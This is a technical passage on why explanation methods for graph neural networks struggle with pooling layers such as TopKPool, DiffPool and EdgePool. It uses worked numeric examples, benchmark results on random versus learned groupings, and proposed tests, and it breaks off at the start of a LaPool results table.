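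GNNExplainer has the same problem from its first round. Its mask values start near one half, where b's score is 1.75 and the layer drops b. The cross-entropy therefore has no gradient, and only the penalties change the mask. The entropy penalty pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer, so whether a value ever rises above 2/3 depends mostly on its random start.

PGExplainer averages the output over sampled graphs, and this average depends smoothly on the edge's probability. The average is 3 when the edge is present half the time and 4.52 when it is present 88.1% of the time. But PGExplainer computes its gradient by differentiating each sampled run, and the gradient of every run is zero. A policy gradient like the one in XGNN would detect the difference because it needs only the outputs.

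#### What the score gate changes

In practice, pooling layers that keep only some nodes multiply those nodes' features by a function of their scores, so that training can adjust the scores. EdgePool, described in *Edge Contraction Pooling for Graph Neural Networks* (Diehl, 2019), scores every edge, merges the two nodes joined by each of the highest-scoring edges, and multiplies the merged features by the edge's score for the same reason.

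With TopKPool's sigmoid as the gate, the outputs of the four-node example become:

| Edge weight w | Nodes kept | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | 4.69 |
| Just above 2/3 | a, b | 4.52 |
| Just below 2/3 | a, c | 0.99 |
| 0 | a, c | 0.99 |

The gradient at w = 1 is now 0.42 instead of zero, and integrated gradients give the edge 0.17. But the output changes by 3.70 in total, so the edge gets only 5% of the credit it should. With a tanh gate, it gets about 2%. Gradients through the gate reflect how b's score scales b's value, but not that the score decides whether b contributes to the output at all. Below w = 2/3 the gradient is still zero, so the gate does not help a GNNExplainer mask that starts at one half.

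A nonzero gradient can therefore be more misleading than a zero one. A user who sees a score of 0 for every edge will suspect a fault, but a score of 0.17 looks like a valid score for a weak edge.

#### Methods that only compare outputs

Black-box methods can find the edge, because deleting it lowers the output from 5 to 1. Shapley values also work. With the features of absent nodes set to zero, as in SubgraphX, the Shapley values in the version without the gate are 0.67 for a, 3.67 for b, −0.33 for c and 1 for d. Node d gets a positive score although its value is 0, because its message lifts b above c. Node c gets a negative score because it can push b out.

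But SubgraphX saves time by sampling only sets of nodes within L steps of the candidate, where L is the number of message-passing layers. No edge joins c to the other nodes, so c would get a score of 0 instead of −0.33. The shortcut works only if nodes interact solely through messages. A node-dropping layer keeps a limited number of nodes, so whether it keeps one node can also depend on another at the opposite end of a molecule.

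### Supernodes that mix their nodes

DiffPool makes no all-or-nothing choice, because each node belongs partly to every supernode. Take a path p–q–r with these assignments:

| Node | Value | Share in supernode 1 | Share in supernode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| q | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| r | 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Supernode 1 has the value 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.9, of which p supplies 62%, q 28% and r 10%. Supernode 2 has the value 3.1. Pooling mixes edges in the same way. The coarse edge between the two supernodes has a weight of 1.00, of which 0.26 comes from the edge p–q and 0.74 from q–r. An explanation that highlights a supernode or a coarse edge is therefore highlighting a blend of everything in the input graph.

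A supernode need not be a connected part of the molecule either. Diehl criticises DiffPool for assigning nodes by their features and ignoring the distance between them. This is slightly overstated, since the assignment GNN also uses the edges, but DiffPool does give identical assignments to two identical groups in equivalent positions at opposite ends of a molecule.

#### Two ways back to the input nodes

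To explain a prediction, each supernode's score has to be divided among the nodes in proportion to what each one contributed. The usual lift operation in pooling libraries does not do this. *Hierarchical Pooling for Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) describes the typical lift as broadcasting values back through the assignment matrix or its pseudoinverse. Suppose CAM gives the two supernodes scores of 2.9 and 3.1. Broadcasting through the assignment matrix gives p a score of 0.9 × 2.9 + 0.1 × 3.1 = 2.92, and gives q 2.94 and r 3.08. These scores are nearly equal, although the nodes contributed 2, 1 and 3, because broadcasting gives each node a share of the whole supernode's score, including what other nodes contributed.

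Even this works only for one pooling layer. With two layers, multiplying the assignment matrices gives each atom's membership in the second set of supernodes, but it doesn't measure the atom's contribution to them, because message passing between the layers mixes the features of the first set. DiffPool's coarse graph is fully connected, so after one step of message passing, supernode 1 contains r's features from supernode 2.

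#### Treating the assignments as constants

The shares of 62%, 28% and 10% are exact only if the assignments are fixed. In DiffPool, a GNN computes the assignments from the graph being explained.

Suppose the edge p–q causes p to be assigned 0.9 to one supernode and 0.1 to the other, and removing it changes only that assignment, to 0.5 each. The next layer adds a bias of −2.5 to each supernode, applies a ReLU and sums the results.

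| Case | Supernode 1 | Supernode 2 | Plain sum | Sum after the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 2.9 | 3.1 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Edge p–q deleted | 2.1 | 3.9 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Edge deleted, assignments held fixed | 2.9 | 3.1 | 6 | 1.0 |

An explainer that holds the pooling assignments fixed gives the edge zero importance, but deleting the edge raises the output by 0.4. The edge affects the output only by changing where p's value is pooled.

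The plain sum is 6 in every row because each node's shares add up to one, so moving a node between supernodes doesn't change the total. If a sum readout came directly after the pooling layer, the grouping could not affect the prediction. It affects the prediction only through the steps between pooling and readout, such as message passing on the coarse graph or a nonlinear layer.

This obstacle is easier to overcome than hard selection. The softmax has no jumps, so integrated gradients can follow the edge's influence through the assignment GNN and give the edge the correct −0.4. It is worth checking that the software does not treat the assignment matrix as a constant.

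However, DiffPool's entropy penalty makes gradient methods less effective. It pushes each node towards a single supernode, which makes the groups easier to read, but the gradient almost vanishes when a node's share in a supernode is near 0 or 1, as it does for PGExplainer's edge weights. As the groups become clearer, DiffPool gets closer to hard selection and integrated gradients need more steps.

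### One edit can regroup the whole graph

Diehl points out that adding nodes to a graph can change TopKPool's result for the whole graph, because the layer ranks all nodes together. Removing nodes can also change the result, and most tests of explanations remove nodes.

In the four-node example without the gate, nodes a and b supply the whole output of 5, so {a, b} is a reasonable explanation. A Fidelity− test deletes c and d and reruns the network. TopKPool and SAGPool usually keep a share of the nodes, here one half, so the layer now keeps only a, and the output falls to 1. The explanation fails the test although it contains every node that contributed a value. If the layer always kept two nodes, the output would stay at 5.

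One way to see what happened is to run each test twice, once as usual and once with the pooling layer's selection kept as it was for the full graph.

| Change to the graph | Selection recomputed | Selection frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Delete the edge d→b | 1 | 5 |
| Delete c and d | 1 | 5 |
| Set b's value to 0 | 1 | 1 |

Regrouping causes the whole fall in the second and third rows and none of it in the last row. Ordinary fidelity scores combine both effects, so a high Fidelity+ for a network with pooling may show only that the explainer found edges near a cutoff. The frozen test also has a weakness, because it forces the network to use a selection it would not have made for the altered graph. The ordinary and frozen tests measure different things, as do deleting edges and silencing messages, so a report should state which test it used.

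DiffPool distorts the same test differently, because it always produces the same number of supernodes. Grattarola and colleagues note that such methods can enlarge a graph with fewer nodes than that. If a layer has ten supernodes and the test keeps only the three atoms of an NO₂ group, pooling turns three nodes into ten. The network probably saw nothing similar in training.

Newer pooling methods still depend on the whole graph. *Graph-dependent pooling* (2026) describes a layer that picks anchor nodes separately for each graph and assigns every node to them by a softmax over attention scores. Suppose a node has scores of 2 and 1 for two anchors, so it is assigned 0.73 to the first and 0.27 to the second. If an edit far from the node replaces the second anchor with one that scores 2, the node is assigned 0.5 to each.

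#### A layer that is only mostly local

Diehl designed EdgePool partly to avoid this problem, and calls it locally independent, meaning that the decision to merge an edge changes only if the scores of its two nodes or their neighbours change. But this isn't quite guaranteed, because EdgePool merges edges in order of score and never merges a node twice.

Suppose four consecutive edges in a chain have scores of 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1, and all other edges nearby have lower scores. EdgePool merges the first edge, which rules out the second, and then merges the third, which rules out the fourth. If an edit lowers the first score to 1.25, EdgePool merges the second and fourth edges instead. All four decisions change, including the one at the far end of the chain, although only the first score changed. This requires scores that fall steadily in one direction, so such chains are probably short in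 most graphs. EdgePool's groups are still easier to trace than DiffPool's, because every node goes into exactly one merged node.

#### Node labels lose their neighbourhood

Pooling also affects explanations of node labels. In the benchmark of Abate and colleagues, the node classifiers pool the graph, process the smaller graph and lift the result back to the original nodes. A node's label can then depend on nodes many more hops away than the model has message-passing layers. GNNExplainer therefore has to search the whole graph instead of only the node's computation graph, which takes more time and leaves many more edges to rank.

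### What current explainers do at a pooling layer

For max pooling, *DEGREE* records which nodes the maximum selected and follows the target and background parts through those nodes. In the four-node example, this rule would record that the layer kept a and b, and would give d a contribution of 0. This correctly shows where the 5 came from, but it doesn't explain why the layer kept b. *DEGREE* gives rules for GCN and graph attention layers, but not for layers that coarsen the graph.

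Networks with pooling often lack the mean readout and single linear classifier that CAM requires. To compare pooling methods, Diehl used the architecture of the DiffPool paper, which averages the node embeddings after each of three blocks, joins the three averages and passes them through two fully connected layers. A CAM map of the last block would ignore the other two, and the second fully connected layer prevents CAM from dividing the class score exactly among the nodes. Grad-CAM works on such networks, but it scores only the nodes of the layer the user chooses.

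#### Masks that no longer fit

GNNExplainer, as Ying and colleagues defined it, multiplies the adjacency matrix by a mask once, at the input, so the mask's effect carries through any pooling layer. *PyG 2.0* (2025), a paper on the PyTorch Geometric library, describes a version that instead masks the messages inside the network by temporarily altering message passing.

In PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*, every message-passing layer multiplies its messages by the same edge mask, which has one entry per edge of the input graph. But *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.pool.topk_pool* deletes all edges to dropped nodes and renumbers the rest, so layers after the pooling layer have fewer messages than the mask has entries. The message-passing code compares the two lengths and normally stops with an error if they differ.

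The lengths can also match by accident. For example, a ring of five nodes has ten directed edges, so its mask has ten entries. If the pooling layer keeps four nodes, six directed edges remain. A GCN layer then adds a loop at each of the four nodes, which makes ten messages. The check passes, the code multiplies the messages by mask values that belong to other edges, and the user gets an explanation without any warning.

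Dense poolers such as DiffPool cause a different problem. The benchmark code of Abate and colleagues switches to dense layers after such a pooler. These layers multiply by the coarse adjacency matrix and don't use the message step that the explainer alters, so the mask is not applied to them. The pooler also computes the coarse graph from the original, unmasked edges. In the path p–q–r, a mask value of 0 on the edge q–r blocks its messages before pooling, but the edge still contributes 0.74 of the coarse edge's total weight of 1.00. The explainer would then measure the effect of removing only part of the edge.

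One simple way around this is to delete edges from the input graph and run the network again, which works with any pooling layer. Another is to pass the mask into the network as an edge weight. When TopKPool deletes edges, its code also deletes their weights, so the remaining weights stay aligned with the remaining edges. This second method requires message-passing layers that use edge weights, and it doesn't solve the problem of the missing gradient.

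Such faults are easy to overlook because tests of explainers, such as the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, rarely include pooling layers.

### No correct grouping to compare with

In datasets with planted motifs, an explanation of the label can be compared with the motif that determined it, but the motif does not determine how a pooling layer should group the nodes. In BA-2Motifs, a layer could merge the five nodes of a house into one supernode, separate the roof from the walls, or keep a single node that had already received the others' messages. Each of these could lead to perfect accuracy.

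For the path p–q–r with a plain sum after pooling, every possible assignment matrix gives an output of 6, so the labels contain no information about which grouping is right. Swapping the names of the two supernodes also leaves the output unchanged, so two matrices for the same grouping can differ entry by entry.

Training can lead a pooling layer to group nodes for reasons unrelated to the label. For example, DiffPool is trained with a penalty for separating adjacent nodes, which Ying and colleagues report made the clusters easier to interpret. If two atoms share a supernode, this may be because the grouping helps classification or because it lowers the penalty, and the trained network does not show which.

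Most evidence about groupings is visual. Liu and colleagues observe that several papers, including the one on DiffPool, show pictures of the clusters without a quantitative measure of their quality. Grattarola and colleagues propose measuring how well a pooling method preserves the node features, preserves the structure of the graph, and adapts to the task. These criteria can rank pooling methods, but they do not determine which atoms of a given molecule belong together.

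This makes it hard to judge whether a grouping is meaningful, but it is less of an obstacle to judging whether an explanation of the grouping correctly describes the layer. For example, if someone claims that the layer kept b because of the edge d→b, anyone can delete the edge and see whether the layer drops b.

### Explaining the grouping itself

Recent post-hoc work has come close to this task. *Hierarchical Pooling and Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) classifies tumours and their tissue of origin from gene activity, using biological networks with tens of thousands of nodes, and computes saliency scores for supernodes. But a clustering algorithm fixes the groups of nodes before training, so the trained network has no part in choosing them. The scores are easier to trace back because the groups are the same for every patient. The paper suggests that trainable pooling might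 improve the results, ideally with learned clusters that each correspond to a single biological pathway. Scores for learned clusters would run into the obstacles described above.

*SliceGX* explains a GNN's output layer by layer, which is close to what a user of pooling needs. But it assumes that every layer works on the nodes of the input graph, and some of those nodes no longer exist after a pooling layer. Other researchers build pooling layers whose groups are meant to be easy to interpret from the start. One such paper, *Everybody Needs a Little HELP* (2023), argues that concepts taken only from the last layer oversimplify what a network does.

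Existing explainers can also be pointed at the pooling step, by explaining its scores instead of the label. In the four-node example, the layer kept b and dropped c because b's score was higher by

(1 + 1.5w) − 2 = 0.5 at w = 1.

This margin has no jumps, so gradients work on it. Input×Gradient on the scoring features gives +1 for b, +1.5 for d and −2 for c, which add up to the margin of 0.5. Without d's message, the margin would be −1 and the layer would have dropped b. For TopKPool and SAGPool, an explanation should compare a kept node with the highest-scoring dropped node, and a dropped node with the lowest-scoring kept node.

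Existing methods apply even more easily to DiffPool. Its assignment GNN gives each node a probability for each supernode, so it is a node classifier whose classes are the supernodes. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and other node-classification methods can explain why it assigned node p to supernode 1. The classes have no names, though, so the explanation describes what leads the GNN to assign a node to supernode 1, without outside knowledge of what supernode 1 should contain.

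An explanation of why two nodes ended up together should use their overlap, which is the sum over supernodes of the product of their shares. The overlap is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for p and q, 0.26 for q and r, and 0.18 for p and r. If deleting the edge p–q changes p's shares to one half each, the overlap of p and q falls to 0.5, so the edge accounts for 0.24 of the original 0.74.

Explaining a margin or an overlap does not show whether the grouping affected the label. Testing this requires changing the grouping and leaving the rest alone. In the four-node example, forcing the layer to keep c instead of b lowers the output from 5 to 1, so the choice was decisive. This test resembles the search that Baldassarre and Azizpour suggested for max pooling.

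In a network with several pooling layers, the margin in a later layer can also jump, because the features it depends on change when an earlier layer keeps different nodes. One can explain each layer separately while holding the earlier selections fixed, but the explanation is valid only for edits that leave those selections unchanged.

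## Checking whether clusters and node scores mean anything

A quick way to explain a grouping is to draw the input graph, usually with each node coloured by its supernode or with the kept nodes highlighted. Such a picture does not show whether the prediction depended on the grouping, and it can even misrepresent the grouping.

### Cluster plots

Ying and colleagues plotted DiffPool's clusters for graphs from COLLAB, a dataset in which each graph is the collaboration network around one researcher. They coloured each node by the supernode it was most strongly assigned to. The colours followed the communities in the network, even when the assignments were trained with only the classification loss. In one graph, most nodes fell into three supernodes, although many more were available.

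This colouring hides how evenly a node is spread across supernodes. A node with shares of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 gets the same colour as a node that belongs entirely to the first supernode, so a layer that barely groups anything can still produce a plot with distinct colours. *Graph-dependent pooling* checked for this with modularity, which compares the number of edges inside clusters with the number expected if edges were random. On hMOF, a dataset of porous crystals, DiffPool's clusters had a modularity of 0.00 at all three pooling levels. So did those of MemPool, a layer that assigns nodes by their similarity to learned reference vectors. Modularity is zero when every pair of nodes overlaps equally, because connected pairs then overlap no more than others. MemPool came close to this, since it used all 32 available supernodes at the first level. These measurements cover one dataset and come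 from a paper that proposes a competing layer.

Nodes with the same colour may also be far apart. Ying and colleagues report that DiffPool sometimes merged distant nodes in molecules, which contain many atoms with similar surroundings, but they do not report this for the COLLAB graphs in the plots. A chemist who sees two distant atoms in the same colour might conclude that the network has found an interaction between them, when the atoms may only have similar neighbours.

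The accuracies in the same paper are another reason for caution. On COLLAB, DiffPool classified 75.5% of graphs correctly with the penalty for separating adjacent nodes and 75.6% without it, so the penalty's more readable clusters did not improve the predictions. On the other four datasets, the penalty added at most 0.7 percentage points. A version that used a fixed clustering algorithm instead of learned assignments reached 82.1% on COLLAB.

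### Node scores on tasks with known answers

To check node scores against a known answer, Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, built three tasks in which they could define the important nodes in advance:

- Colour counting: the nodes of a random graph are red, green or blue, and the network has to count the green ones. Only green nodes matter, and the edges are irrelevant.
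- Triangle counting: a node matters in proportion to the number of triangles it belongs to.
- Digit recognition: each handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset becomes a graph of up to 75 superpixels (patches of similar pixels). The patches that are not black count as important.

The pooling layer scores each node with a trained vector, as TopKPool does, and normalizes the scores with a softmax. It then keeps either a fixed fraction of the nodes (top-k) or all nodes above a threshold. Knyazev and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the scores ranked important nodes above the others.

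Networks without a pooling layer have no such scores, so for these they removed one node at a time and computed

αᵢ = |yᵢ − y| / Σⱼ |yⱼ − y|,

where y is the prediction for the full graph and yᵢ the prediction without node i. If a network counts perfectly, this formula gives exactly the right answer. Removing one of four green nodes lowers the count by 1 and removing any other node changes nothing, so each green node gets a score of ¼. In triangle counting, removing a node destroys exactly the triangles it belongs to. The absolute value has a drawback, because it treats evidence for and against a label alike.

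The table shows results for colour counting. "Larger" graphs are up to several times the size of the training graphs, and the AUC covers all the test sets together. ChebyNet is a GNN whose layers also use averages over wider neighbourhoods.

| Network | Accuracy, original sizes | Accuracy, larger graphs | Accuracy, larger graphs with new colours | AUC of node scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, global readout only | 96% | 71% | 26% | 0.992 (node removal) |
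| GIN, top-k | 99.6% | 17% | 9% | 0.75 |
| GIN, top-k, supervised scores | 87% | 39% | 28% | 0.999 |
| GIN, threshold, supervised scores | 100% | 96% | 89% | 0.998 |
| ChebyNet, threshold | 80% | 16% | 11% | 0.67 |
| ChebyNet, threshold, weakly supervised scores | 100% | 90% | 73% | 0.999 |

The top-k GIN was almost perfect on graphs like those in its training set, but it failed on larger graphs, and its node scores ranked a green node above a non-green one only three times in four. Someone who tested it only on graphs like the training ones could have concluded that the node scores explained its success.

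However, the AUCs of 0.75 and 0.992 describe different networks. The 0.992 is for node removal on the GIN without pooling, and the 0.75 is for the top-k scores in the other GIN. The lower AUC means that the top-k layer often gave high scores to the wrong nodes for the task. It doesn't mean that the scores are an inaccurate record of what the layer did. Testing whether the top-k GIN's predictions depended on its high-scoring nodes would require removing nodes from that network too.

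For the supervised versions, Knyazev and colleagues added a loss that pushed the scores towards the known answer. The top-k GIN then ranked the nodes almost perfectly, but its accuracy on larger graphs was still only 39%. A likely cause is that the layer keeps a fixed fraction of the nodes. If it keeps five of ten nodes, it drops two green nodes when seven are green, and keeps two that aren't green when three are. A plot of the kept nodes would be wrong in both cases, even though the scores are right. With a threshold instead of a fixed fraction, the supervised GIN reached 96%.

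Without supervision, the result depended mostly on the random starting values of the scoring vector. Knyazev and colleagues ran colour counting 100 times and never saw a network recover from a poor start. They trace this to a feedback loop in which the score multiplies the node's features and therefore also the gradient that trains them, so the network learns most from the nodes it already scores highly.

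On the digits, ChebyNet with top-k pooling had an average AUC of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.37 across runs. With a spread that large, some runs must have ranked the background above the digit. Average accuracy was still 92.9%, so networks from two runs could both classify most images correctly while one highlighted the digit and the other the background.

The correct explanation is less certain for the digits than for the counting tasks. Node removal had an AUC of only 0.72 for a ChebyNet without pooling, even though the network was 97.4% accurate. The network may have used the positions of black patches, which also carry information about the digit's shape. If so, a correct explanation would include them.

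Since true node importance is usually unknown, Knyazev and colleagues also tried weak supervision. They trained a network without pooling, computed its node-removal scores on the training graphs, and used these as targets for the pooling layer of a second network. In colour counting this worked almost as well as supervision. In triangle counting it raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.88, but accuracy on larger graphs was 30%, the same as without a pooling layer. On the protein dataset D&D, with training graphs of at most 200 nodes and larger test graphs, accuracy was 29.7% with a maximum readout, 51.9% with unsupervised pooling and 54.3% with weak supervision. Node scores can therefore help a network generalise, but they can't be checked on proteins because the true node importance is unknown.

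### Random groups that work as well

Mesquita, Souza and Kaski (2020), in *Rethinking pooling in graph neural networks*, tested whether networks need sensible clusters at all. They took three pooling methods, replaced only the grouping step and trained each network 20 times:

- Graclus, a clustering algorithm that pairs nearby nodes. They ran it on the complement graph, which has an edge wherever the original has none, so that it grouped nodes that were not connected.
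- DiffPool, with the learned assignment matrix replaced by random numbers drawn once before training.
- MemPool, with its assignments replaced by random ones in the same way.

NCI1 and ZINC contain molecules, IMDB-B contains networks of actors, and SMNIST contains digits as superpixels. The first three result columns are accuracies in percent. For ZINC, the table shows the error, so lower is better.

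| Grouping | NCI1 | IMDB-B | SMNIST | ZINC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graclus | 80.1 | 69.9 | 94.3 | 0.429 |
| Graclus on the complement graph | 80.2 | 70.9 | 94.5 | 0.431 |
| DiffPool, learned | 76.9 | 68.5 | 89.6 | 0.459 |
| DiffPool, random (uniform) | 76.8 | 68.7 | 89.4 | 0.457 |
| MemPool, learned | 80.2 | 69.9 | 92.4 | 0.409 |
| MemPool, random | 80.2 | 66.8 | 94.0 | 0.400 |
| No pooling layer, mean readout | 79.7 | 71.1 | 95.2 | 0.443 |

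Apart from MemPool on IMDB-B, the altered networks performed about as well as the originals or better. A network with no pooling layer also performed comparably. Multiplying DiffPool's penalty for separating adjacent nodes by 1,000 left the validation loss on the task practically unchanged.

Mesquita and colleagues looked for the cause in the embeddings. After the first message-passing layers, the nodes of a graph had nearly the same vector, and pooling made them even more similar. If every node has the vector h, a supernode's vector in DiffPool is h times the sum of the shares assigned to it, so the grouping can change only the vector's length, not its direction. Graclus takes the maximum over each group, so every supernode's vector is h regardless of the grouping.

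To test this explanation, they left only one message-passing layer before the first pooling layer, so the embeddings had less chance to become uniform. Most networks became less accurate, but on SMNIST Graclus now reached 89.1%, compared with 81.0% for its complement version. This suggests that grouping nearby nodes can matter when their embeddings still differ. DiffPool still scored about the same with learned clusters (66.6%) as with random ones (66.4%).

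A clear cluster map can thus describe a part of the network that the prediction does not need. Mesquita and colleagues trained a new network for each kind of grouping, so their result shows that these tasks can be solved without learned clusters. A particular trained DiffPool may still depend on its clusters. GInX-Eval also retrains the network, so it has the same limitation. Explaining an existing network requires changing the grouping inside that network.

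### Where the grouping does matter

Bianchi and Lachi (2023), in *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks*, object that Mesquita and colleagues tested only pooling methods that retain their information even with random groups. They judge a pooling layer by the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a procedure that repeatedly relabels every node according to its own label and its neighbours' labels. If two graphs end up with different collections of labels, they are different graphs. Standard message passing can separate at most the graphs that this test separates. Bianchi and Lachi prove that two such graphs remain distinguishable after pooling under three conditions:

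1. Message passing before the pooling layer gives the two graphs different sums of node embeddings.
2. Every node's shares add up to the same positive constant.
3. Each supernode's vector is the sum of the node embeddings, weighted by their shares.

Under the last two conditions, the supernode vectors always add up to a constant times the sum of the node embeddings. This is why the path p–q–r had a plain sum of 6 under every grouping. If two graphs have different sums before pooling, their supernodes must differ too. TopKPool and SAGPool do not meet the conditions, because a dropped node has no share. DiffPool meets them, but a random matrix whose rows add up to one does too, so meeting the conditions is no evidence that the groups are meaningful.

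Bianchi and Lachi then built a dataset on which the layer after pooling matters to the prediction. Its 3,000 graphs encode logical formulas, and the task is to predict whether each formula can be satisfied. After two message-passing layers, the pooling layer removes about 90% of the nodes, and a third message-passing layer runs on the graph that remains.

| Grouping | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No pooling layer | 99.3% |
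| Graclus | 99.9% |
| Graclus on the complement graph | 91.9% |
| DiffPool | 97.0% |
| Random assignment matrix | 91.7% |
| TopKPool | 67.9% |
| Random node scores | 62.8% |

Here, accuracy was five to eight percentage points lower with random or non-local groups than with DiffPool and Graclus, so the finding of Mesquita and colleagues does not hold for every task. The result for node dropping is weaker because TopKPool's accuracy had a standard deviation of 13.9 points over ten data splits, so its lead over random scores could easily be chance. The network without pooling also solved the task, so the groups only had to preserve the information that the last layer needed.

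Larger comparisons do not settle whether the clusters matter. *A Comprehensive Graph Pooling Benchmark* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 pooling methods on 28 datasets and found that none was best on all of them. Clustering methods did better than node dropping on graph regression, perhaps because dropping nodes loses information about the whole graph. But the graph classification comparison includes neither random groups nor a network without pooling, so a high score there could come from the rest of the network. The node classification comparison did include a network without pooling, which had the second-best average rank among the 12 methods compared. Pooling still helped a great deal on some small datasets. On Texas, a network of web pages, the best-ranked method, KMISPool, reached 81%, against 57% without pooling.

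#### Gains reported in 2026

Some of the disagreement may come from the datasets. *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Pooling-Induced Substructures* fitted a statistical model of nested communities to the graphs of several benchmarks. In ZINC and NCI1, two of the four main datasets that Mesquita and colleagues used, the model found only one community in almost every graph, so a pooling layer had little group structure to find. COLLAB and the Reddit datasets had much more.

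The paper proposes a network that passes messages within groups of nodes as well as across the whole graph. The groups are computed from the graph's structure before training, for example with a community detection algorithm. On COLLAB, with groups built from cliques (sets of nodes all connected to one another), the network reached 78.1% accuracy, compared with 70.4% for ordinary pooling with the same groups and 74.9% for a GIN without pooling. When predicting the size of the largest set of nodes with no edges between them, its error was on average 25% lower than the GIN's on graphs with nested communities, but 0.7% higher on graphs without them.

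These gains support using groups, but not reading learned clusters as explanations, because the network did not learn its groups. On the paper's synthetic tasks, whose labels depend on communities, DiffPool did not beat the networks without pooling. The main comparison also lacks random groups of the same sizes, which would show how much the choice of groups contributed.

Other recent layers learn how far to shrink each graph. Castellana and Bianchi (2025), in *BN-Pool*, argue that a fixed number of supernodes produces redundant pooled graphs that are harder to interpret. Their layer infers the number for each graph, and they report accuracy equal to or better than that of existing methods. But when *Graph-dependent pooling* tested BN-Pool on hMOF, the layer used almost all of its 32 supernodes at the first level and its clusters had a modularity of zero, so an adaptive method can still produce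 uninformative clusters on some data.

The anchor-based layer proposed in *Graph-dependent pooling* had the lowest error among ten pooling methods on all five prediction targets, and its clusters had a modularity of 0.39 at the first level. The anchors were fairly stable. Between training runs with different seeds, the overlap (shared anchors divided by distinct anchors) was 0.581, compared with 0.071 for random sets of the same size. Two equally large sets with an overlap of 0.581 share about 73% of their anchors. In HKUST-1, a well-known crystal for capturing carbon dioxide, every run chose all 24 copper sites where the gas mainly binds.

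This is much better evidence than a single plot because it shows that the layer picks out the same recognisable parts of a crystal each time, but it does not show that the prediction depends on those parts. A version that kept a fixed fraction of nodes, matched to the average number of anchors, had similar accuracy, so the gain does not come from choosing a different number of anchors for each graph. Replacing the anchors with random nodes in the trained network would test more directly whether the prediction depends on them.

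### Tests to run

The following tests work for any learned pooling layer, including those designed for readable groups, such as LaPool and HELP.

1. Train the same network without the pooling layer and compare accuracy.
2. In the trained network, shuffle the rows of the assignment matrix among the nodes of each graph, and record how the class score and the label change.
3. Train the network again with random assignments that stay fixed throughout.
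4. For a node-dropping layer, shuffle the node scores instead of the assignments.
5. Remove each node in turn and compare the change in the output with the node's pooling score.
6. Repeat all of this with several training seeds.

Shuffling rows changes less than inserting a new random matrix, because it preserves the sizes of the supernodes and how sharply nodes belong to them. The three rows for the path p–q–r can be ordered in six ways. The order makes no difference to a plain sum, but with the bias of −2.5 and the ReLU used earlier, the output ranges from 1.0 to 1.9, so the grouping matters there.

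Shuffling and retraining can give different answers:

| Shuffling in the trained network | Training with random groups | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels stay the same | Accuracy stays the same | The prediction does not need the clusters |
| Labels change | Accuracy stays the same | This network uses its clusters, but another could do without them |
| Labels change | Accuracy falls | The network uses its clusters, and the task benefits from sensible groups |

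Shuffling may produce a coarse graph unlike any the network was trained on, so a large change in the output is not conclusive on its own. Shuffling only a few rows at first helps show whether the output changes gradually.

In a node-dropping layer with a score gate, the scores affect both which nodes are kept and how the gate scales them. Shuffling the scores for only one of these uses at a time separates the two effects. In the four-node example without the gate, the layer keeps a and b and the output is 5, while a randomly chosen pair gives 2.5 on average, so the choice of nodes matters in this network.

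Comparing the scores with node removal can still change the explanation. The table assumes that the layer always keeps two nodes.

| Node | Pooling score | Kept? | Fall in output when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | Yes | 1 |
| b | 2.5 | Yes | 4 |
| c | 2 | No | 0 |
| d | 1.5 | No | 4 |

Node d has the lowest score and would be missing from a plot of kept nodes, but removing it changes the output as much as removing b does, because the layer keeps b only if b receives d's message. Node a has the highest score but contributes little. Removing each node in turn takes N + 1 runs of the network for a graph with N nodes, including one run on the full graph. Like other deletion tests, this is worth repeating with the layer's selection of nodes held fixed.

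The overlap between the sets of nodes kept under different random seeds should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If a layer keeps half the nodes of a large graph, two random selections have a Jaccard overlap of about one third. For clusters, the overlap should be computed on the pairs of nodes that each run puts in the same cluster, because these pairs do not depend on how the run numbers its supernodes.

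## Designing pooling whose groups can be read

Shuffling a pooling layer's assignments can show that a network depends on its groups, but not what any group represents. Several researchers have therefore designed layers whose groups a chemist or biologist should be able to name. In practice, these groups are connected pieces of the graph, and the same kind of piece goes into the same kind of group wherever it occurs.

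### Molecular fragments: LaPool

Noutahi, Beaini and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Sparse Graph Representation Learning with Laplacian Pooling*, designed LaPool for molecules. They argue that DiffPool and TopKPool work best when neighbouring nodes have similar features, which is rarely true of atoms. LaPool builds its groups as follows:

1. For each atom i, measure how much its vector differs from those of its neighbours: sᵢ = ‖Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖.
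2. Make every atom whose value exceeds those of all its neighbours a centroid, the core of a group.
3. Score each remaining atom against each centroid by the cosine similarity of their vectors, divided by the number of bonds between them.
4. Turn the scores into shares with sparsemax. Like a softmax, it returns shares that add up to one, but some can be exactly zero.
5. Compute the smaller graph from the shares much as DiffPool does.

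For the path a–b–c with embeddings 3, 6 and 5, the values of s are 3, 4 and 1, so b is the only centroid and all three nodes form one group. The number of groups therefore depends on the molecule.

Even with sparsemax, atoms are often split between groups. Suppose an atom has a similarity of 0.9 to two centroids, one bond and three bonds away. Dividing by distance gives scores of 0.9 and 0.3, which sparsemax turns into shares of 0.8 and 0.2, compared with 0.65 and 0.35 for softmax. With two centroids, a share reaches zero only if the scores differ by at least 1, which hardly ever happens if the embeddings have no negative entries. Noutahi and colleagues also propose a version that limits each atom to centroids within a few bonds, which gives cleaner boundaries.

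They tested LaPool on about 17,000 molecules. The two tasks were to detect 86 molecular fragments and to detect 55 structural alerts, patterns that chemists associate with toxicity. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in percent. Graph U-Net is Gao and Ji's network, which uses TopKPool.

| Network | F1, fragments | F1, alerts | Match of atom scores with the toxic ring |
|---|---|---|---|
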